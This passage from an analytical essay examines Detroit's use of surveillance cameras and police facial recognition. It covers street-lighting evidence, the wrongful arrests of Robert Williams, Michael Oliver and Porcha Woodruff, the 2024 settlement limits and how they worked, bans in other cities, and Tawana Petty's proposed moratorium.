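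The programme's growth shows demand, but police also actively recruited businesses, and in 2018 Mayor Duggan said he would make the programme compulsory for those open late at night. A small group of business owners also cannot speak for residents, who may feel differently about cameras outside their homes. Riverwise conceded that many people in the community thought the risks were worth taking if most of them would be safer. It quoted a woman who had asked at a police commission hearing why anyone doing nothing wrong should worry.

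Petty answers that people want safety but the city is offering them surveillance. She told Wildgen that neighbourhoods lacking secure food, housing, water, education, jobs and mental health support should be provided with them. In a passage that Riverwise quotes, the June 2019 report she worked on cited research showing that crime rises when public welfare cannot support people, and argued that reinvestment would reduce crime if it did not displace residents.

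Petty's argument may be right about the causes of crime, but it doesn't address a shopkeeper's fear of being robbed tonight. A city can also pay for both housing and cameras if its budget allows, so it doesn't always have to choose between them. Petty's case would be stronger if she could point to an alternative that works as quickly as cameras are supposed to.

### The street-lighting alternative

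Street lighting is her best candidate, and researchers have tested it more rigorously than Project Green Light. *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (2019), by Aaron Chalfin, Benjamin Hansen and colleagues, reports a trial in New York's public housing. The researchers randomly chose half of about 80 high-crime developments to receive bright temporary light towers for six months in 2016. Serious outdoor crime at night fell by about 36 percent. Random assignment makes other explanations for this result less likely than in the comparisons of Detroit businesses.

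The trial supports Petty's claim that lighting can increase safety, but the towers were much brighter than ordinary streetlights. Drawing on a wider set of studies, CrimeSolutions rates both improved street lighting and public surveillance cameras as promising against crime overall and property crime, but ineffective against violent crime. Project Green Light also requires businesses to light their exteriors brightly, so its evaluations tested lights and cameras together, and they still found no effect on violence. The main advantage of lighting may therefore be the last one Petty gives, that it does not jeopardize residents' liberties, since streetlights do not record who walks under them.

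From 2014 Detroit installed about 65,000 LED streetlights but left dark gaps in the middle of some blocks. In July 2026 Mayor Mary Sheffield unveiled the first of the lights meant to fill those gaps (Friel and Murphy, 2026, *Detroit begins installing more than 3,000 new streetlights to brighten neighborhoods*). Sheffield, who had worked with surveillance opponents on a "Detroiters' Bill of Rights" as a council member, put $1 million towards the project, according to the City of Detroit's *Mayor Sheffield, Public Lighting Authority announce plan to restore Mid-Block Lighting*. Marquetta Shah, who lives near one of the new lights, said she had been keeping her children indoors at night because the street was too dark. Police chief Todd Bettison also welcomed the lights, saying they would make the streets safer for residents and first responders.

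## Wrongful arrests in Detroit: stricter rules or a ban

Detroit police have arrested at least three people after facial recognition suggested the wrong suspect: Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff. All three are Black. Their cases help show whether better rules could have prevented the arrests or whether the city needed the ban Petty wanted.

### How police came to arrest Robert Williams

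In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He wore a baseball cap, and the cameras, which filmed him from above, never captured his face clearly. A salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds, but police never got an identification from anyone who had been in the shop.

The table follows the investigation as the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes it. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, but police leaders had already admitted several of the mistakes at a public meeting in July 2020, where the city's top lawyer said Detroit would concede liability.

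| Date | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | A detective chose a dark, blurry still, and Detroit's analysts sent it to the Michigan State Police | Police: unsuitable image, and no policy on image quality |
| March 2019 | The search matched the still to Williams's expired licence photo, but not to his current one | Software: false match, which the state police passed on as a lead |
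| May 2019 | Detective Donald Bussa took over the case after new rules had begun to require a second examiner | Police: nobody went back to review the old lead |
| July 2019 | A security contractor who had seen only the video picked Williams from six photographs | Police: she was not an eyewitness, and a detective had told her about the match |
| July 2019 | Bussa requested a warrant without disclosing that the contractor had not seen the theft | Police: misleading request |
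| January 2020 | Officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and daughters | Police: nobody had checked where he was during the theft |

Williams had been driving home from work at the time of the theft. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face, and they realized he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

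Police made most of the mistakes. The state's report carried a warning in capital letters that the lead was not probable cause for an arrest, and James Craig, then police chief, called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the software's one mistake made the others possible. Williams lived in a suburb, had never been convicted of a crime and had last visited a Shinola shop in 2014. Without the search, Bussa would have had no apparent reason to show a witness Williams's photograph.

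Bussa also investigated Michael Oliver. A search wrongly suggested that Oliver was the man in a phone video of an assault and theft. The ACLU alleges that the man in the video had no tattoos, whereas Oliver's arms were covered in them. A witness still picked Oliver from a line-up. Police arrested him in July 2019, on the day Bussa requested the warrant for Williams, and held him for three days.

At the July 2020 meeting, Craig and his deputy, James White, said that the September 2019 policy would have prevented Williams's arrest. They were probably right, because it ruled out searches for shoplifting. But it did not prevent the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours in February 2023 on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. The policy allowed searches for violent crimes, and although it required three approvals, a detective still went straight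 from the search result to a line-up. In a brief in Woodruff's lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification resting solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. The line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues supports this, since participants often chose the lookalike that the software had found.

### Detroit's share of the known cases

Petty told Wildgen in 2024 that Detroit had "nearly half" of the country's known cases of misidentification by police using facial recognition. That is no longer true. In 2026 Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, listed 14 people whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on false results. Detroit had three of these cases, or 21 percent, which was still more than any other police department.

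Petty may have been right at the time. Ten of the 14 arrests had happened by the end of August 2024, but some were not yet public. Kimberlee Williams, for example, spent six months in jail from June 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Her case was added to the list only in 2026. If seven cases were public when Petty spoke, Detroit's three would have made up 43 percent of them.

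More recent counts differ on Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* called him the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested after a facial match, but he was already among the 14 on Yu and Wessler's list. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes him only as one of 15 known cases. The case added since Yu and Wessler's list may be that of a North Carolina man whose three months in jail had become public a week earlier, though the ACLU does not say so.

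Neither count appears to include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose arrest in Kentucky in 2024 led to a lawsuit. The ACLU's list of states with such arrests omits Kentucky. Adding him would make at least 16 cases and bring Detroit's share to just under a fifth. That total is a minimum because people may never learn that a face search led police to them. Detroit's share may look large partly because campaigners and lawyers have watched its police closely.

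Most of the people on the list are Black, as Yu and Wessler note, but Kimberlee Williams and Dillon are white. Their cases support Petty's 2019 warning that the technology threatened every Michigander. They are also consistent with the accuracy gap, since a group with a lower error rate still has some errors.

### Detroit chooses rules

Campaigners won some restrictions before the first of these arrests became public. The 2019 policy let the department dismiss officers for misuse and required it to report any misuse to the mayor, the council and the Board of Police Commissioners within 24 hours. Data for Black Lives credited these provisions to public pressure but considered them small victories, because it thought police should not use the technology at all.

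In September 2020, after the arrests of Williams and Oliver became public, the city council approved a two-year, $220,000 maintenance contract with DataWorks Plus. According to Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract*, Petty told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Raquel Castaneda-Lopez, who voted against the contract, agreed that this was the central issue. James Tate voted for the contract because many victims of crime did not feel safe and wanted police to have every available tool.

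Police said that the 106 searches they had made so far that year had helped with 12 arrests, or about one for every nine searches. This suggests that the searches had some value, but the figures don't show how many of those arrests led to convictions, or how many of the suspects police would have found anyway.

In 2021 the council passed the surveillance ordinance that Petty had asked for, which gave the council a vote on new surveillance technology but did not ban any. Campaigners had also taken their case to the commission revising Detroit's charter, the city's equivalent of a constitution. Data for Black Lives wrote that the revised charter would ban facial recognition, but voters rejected the charter in August 2021. The result is a poor measure of what Detroiters thought about facial recognition, because the proposal also covered water bills, public transport, disability rights and much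 else, and the mayor had attacked it as too expensive.

The strictest rules came out of Williams's lawsuit. Chief White had announced in August 2023, after Woodruff's case, that police would need other evidence of a suspect's "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. In June 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000, as ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reported, and accepted binding limits. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit's police may no longer:

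- arrest someone based solely on facial recognition results;
- arrest someone based solely on a photo line-up that directly follows a search;
- hold a line-up based solely on a lead, without independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

The limit on line-ups closes a gap in the 2019 policy. Under the new limit, Bussa would have needed other evidence connecting Williams with the theft, such as a phone record, before showing Williams's photograph to anyone. Defendants also have a chance to challenge a facial recognition search, because police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used one, as Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported.

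The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) bars the city from weakening these protections for four years, and the court can enforce the agreement for the same period. From mid-2028, police could ask the Board of Police Commissioners to relax the rules. A ban passed by the council would last until a later council repealed it.

The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete, but could not immediately summarize its findings. The findings could reveal wrongful arrests that nobody has sued over.

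### Whether the rules worked

Detroit's police made 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, their busiest year, and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The department's own 2021 report implies 139 for that year. Searches fell to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023.

The department attributes the decline to its stricter policy. The timing partly supports this, since most of the fall came after White's announcement and the settlement. But searches had already fallen by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, so something else may have contributed. Police might also have moved their searches elsewhere, though the department says its reports include the searches it asks the state police to run. BridgeDetroit requested the state's records, which could confirm the department's claim,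 but was still waiting for them when it published its report.

The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, and the Detroit Police Department reported no searches that violated policy in 2025, up to mid-September. That is encouraging, but police have made too few searches to show that each one is now safer. They reported a total of 351 searches for 2020, 2021 and 2023, which led to one known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. They reported only 38 from January 2024 to March 2026. At the earlier rate, 38 searches would lead to about 0.1 wrongful arrests, so zero was the most likely number even if the new rules made no search safer.

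The rules may still have prevented wrongful arrests by discouraging searches. A ban would prevent them more completely, and police might not lose much, since only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Ramis Wadood, one of Williams's lawyers at the ACLU, welcomed the decline but told BridgeDetroit that the number "should be zero". But three of those nine searches concerned murders, and one good lead in a murder case could matter a great deal. The department says it does not know how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, so it is hard to judge how useful the technology is.

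Other tools can also lead to wrongful police action. Petty told Wildgen that police impounded a Detroiter's car for three weeks because of data from a licence plate reader. Neither the settlement nor a ban on facial recognition would prevent that.

### Whether police would obey rules or a ban

In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) argues that police have repeatedly shown they cannot be trusted with the technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that published the article on its website, considers facial recognition too dangerous for police even if it is fully accurate.

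Osorio's lawsuit in Kentucky describes the kind of failure that worries Guariglia. According to the complaint, Florence police policy treated a match only as a lead, but detective Ryan Kilmer relied on a match alone to identify Osorio as a check fraud suspect. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

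The Kentucky ruling could make officers more careful because it denied Kilmer immunity from the lawsuit at this stage, though it does not decide whether Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. It is narrower than Detroit's settlement because it addresses a match with no corroboration. Bussa could have said that a line-up corroborated the match to Williams, even though the contractor had seen only the same poor video. Detroit's rules now exclude that kind of corroboration.

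New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then loosened the ban in 2022 to allow its use in specific investigations after a crime. Police reportedly still received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network, and made dozens of arrests, according to the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*. If so, the 2022 rules failed to confine police to those investigations. But police who ignore rules might also ignore a ban, particularly if a private group or another police force runs the search. A ban would at least be easier to check, because any use would break it. To check whether police followed Detroit's rules, an outsider must find out what other evidence a detective had and when the detective obtained it.

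Boston and Oakland, the cities Petty cited as models in 2020, have no wrongful arrests on Yu and Wessler's list. This is weak evidence that their bans work, because most cities without a ban have none either. Milwaukee's police department has also stopped using the technology, but *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that cases involving past use remain in the criminal justice system. Detroit's settlement addressed old cases through an audit, which a ban would not include unless lawmakers added it.

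Bans on facial recognition do not seem to be spreading quickly. The ACLU counted at least 20 US jurisdictions with one in early 2023 and still counted "more than 20" in 2026. Meanwhile, rules on how the technology is used have become more common. At least 15 states now restrict or regulate it, and Indiana has put a protection like Detroit's into state law.

Congress has not passed the federal bill that Petty supported, though its sponsors introduced it in 2020, 2021 and 2023. The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog backed the bill as the best route to a national policy. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), they warned that people in power would want to use the software more often if it were perfectly accurate. They quoted Williams, who had written that even if the technology became accurate, "I don't want my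 daughters' faces to be part of some government database". Detroit's settlement restricts what police may do with a search result, but his daughters could still end up in the state's database when they get driver's licences.

### Petty's moratorium proposal

Petty was willing to support regulating AI more generally. In the 2023 Democracy Now! debate *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, she cited false arrests as a present harm that warnings about future AI had overshadowed, and praised the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a starting point. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who had warned that AI could cause human extinction, replied that society could address both kinds of risk, and Bengio added that the same regulations would help with both.

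Petty told Wildgen in 2024 that she still wanted a ban on police and government use of facial recognition. But she had reached the "reluctant and unfortunate conclusion" that most predominantly Black cities were unlikely to adopt one, especially those struggling with crime. Detroit had rejected a ban more than once, and New Orleans had loosened its ban as, in Petty's view, the sympathy that followed George Floyd's murder faded.

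Petty mentioned Jackson, Mississippi, as a city whose ban appeared to have survived, but she described it as only about 50 percent Black. It was roughly 80 percent Black in the 2020 census. Jackson is therefore a better counterexample to her pessimism than she realized, though it does not refute her claim, which was about most cities.

Where a ban was not achievable, Petty proposed a moratorium until "racial disparities can be eradicated". Her condition covered discrimination in how police use the software as well as unequal error rates, so equal error rates alone would not meet it. A moratorium that ended once the software was equally accurate for everyone would conflict with her view that surveillance is harmful even when it is accurate, because police could then resume searching people's photographs.

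A condition this broad might never be met, and the moratorium would then work much like a ban. Petty did not say who would decide that the disparities had ended, or what evidence they would need. A city council eager to resume searches could choose an easy standard, such as a good result in NIST testing.

Even a strict test would leave out part of Petty's case, because a police force could in principle treat every racial group equally and still watch all of them too closely. The moratorium makes sense as a compromise that might win votes from people who worry about bias but do not oppose surveillance itself. For Petty, though, ending it once the disparities were gone would still leave the loss of privacy she warned about in 2019.
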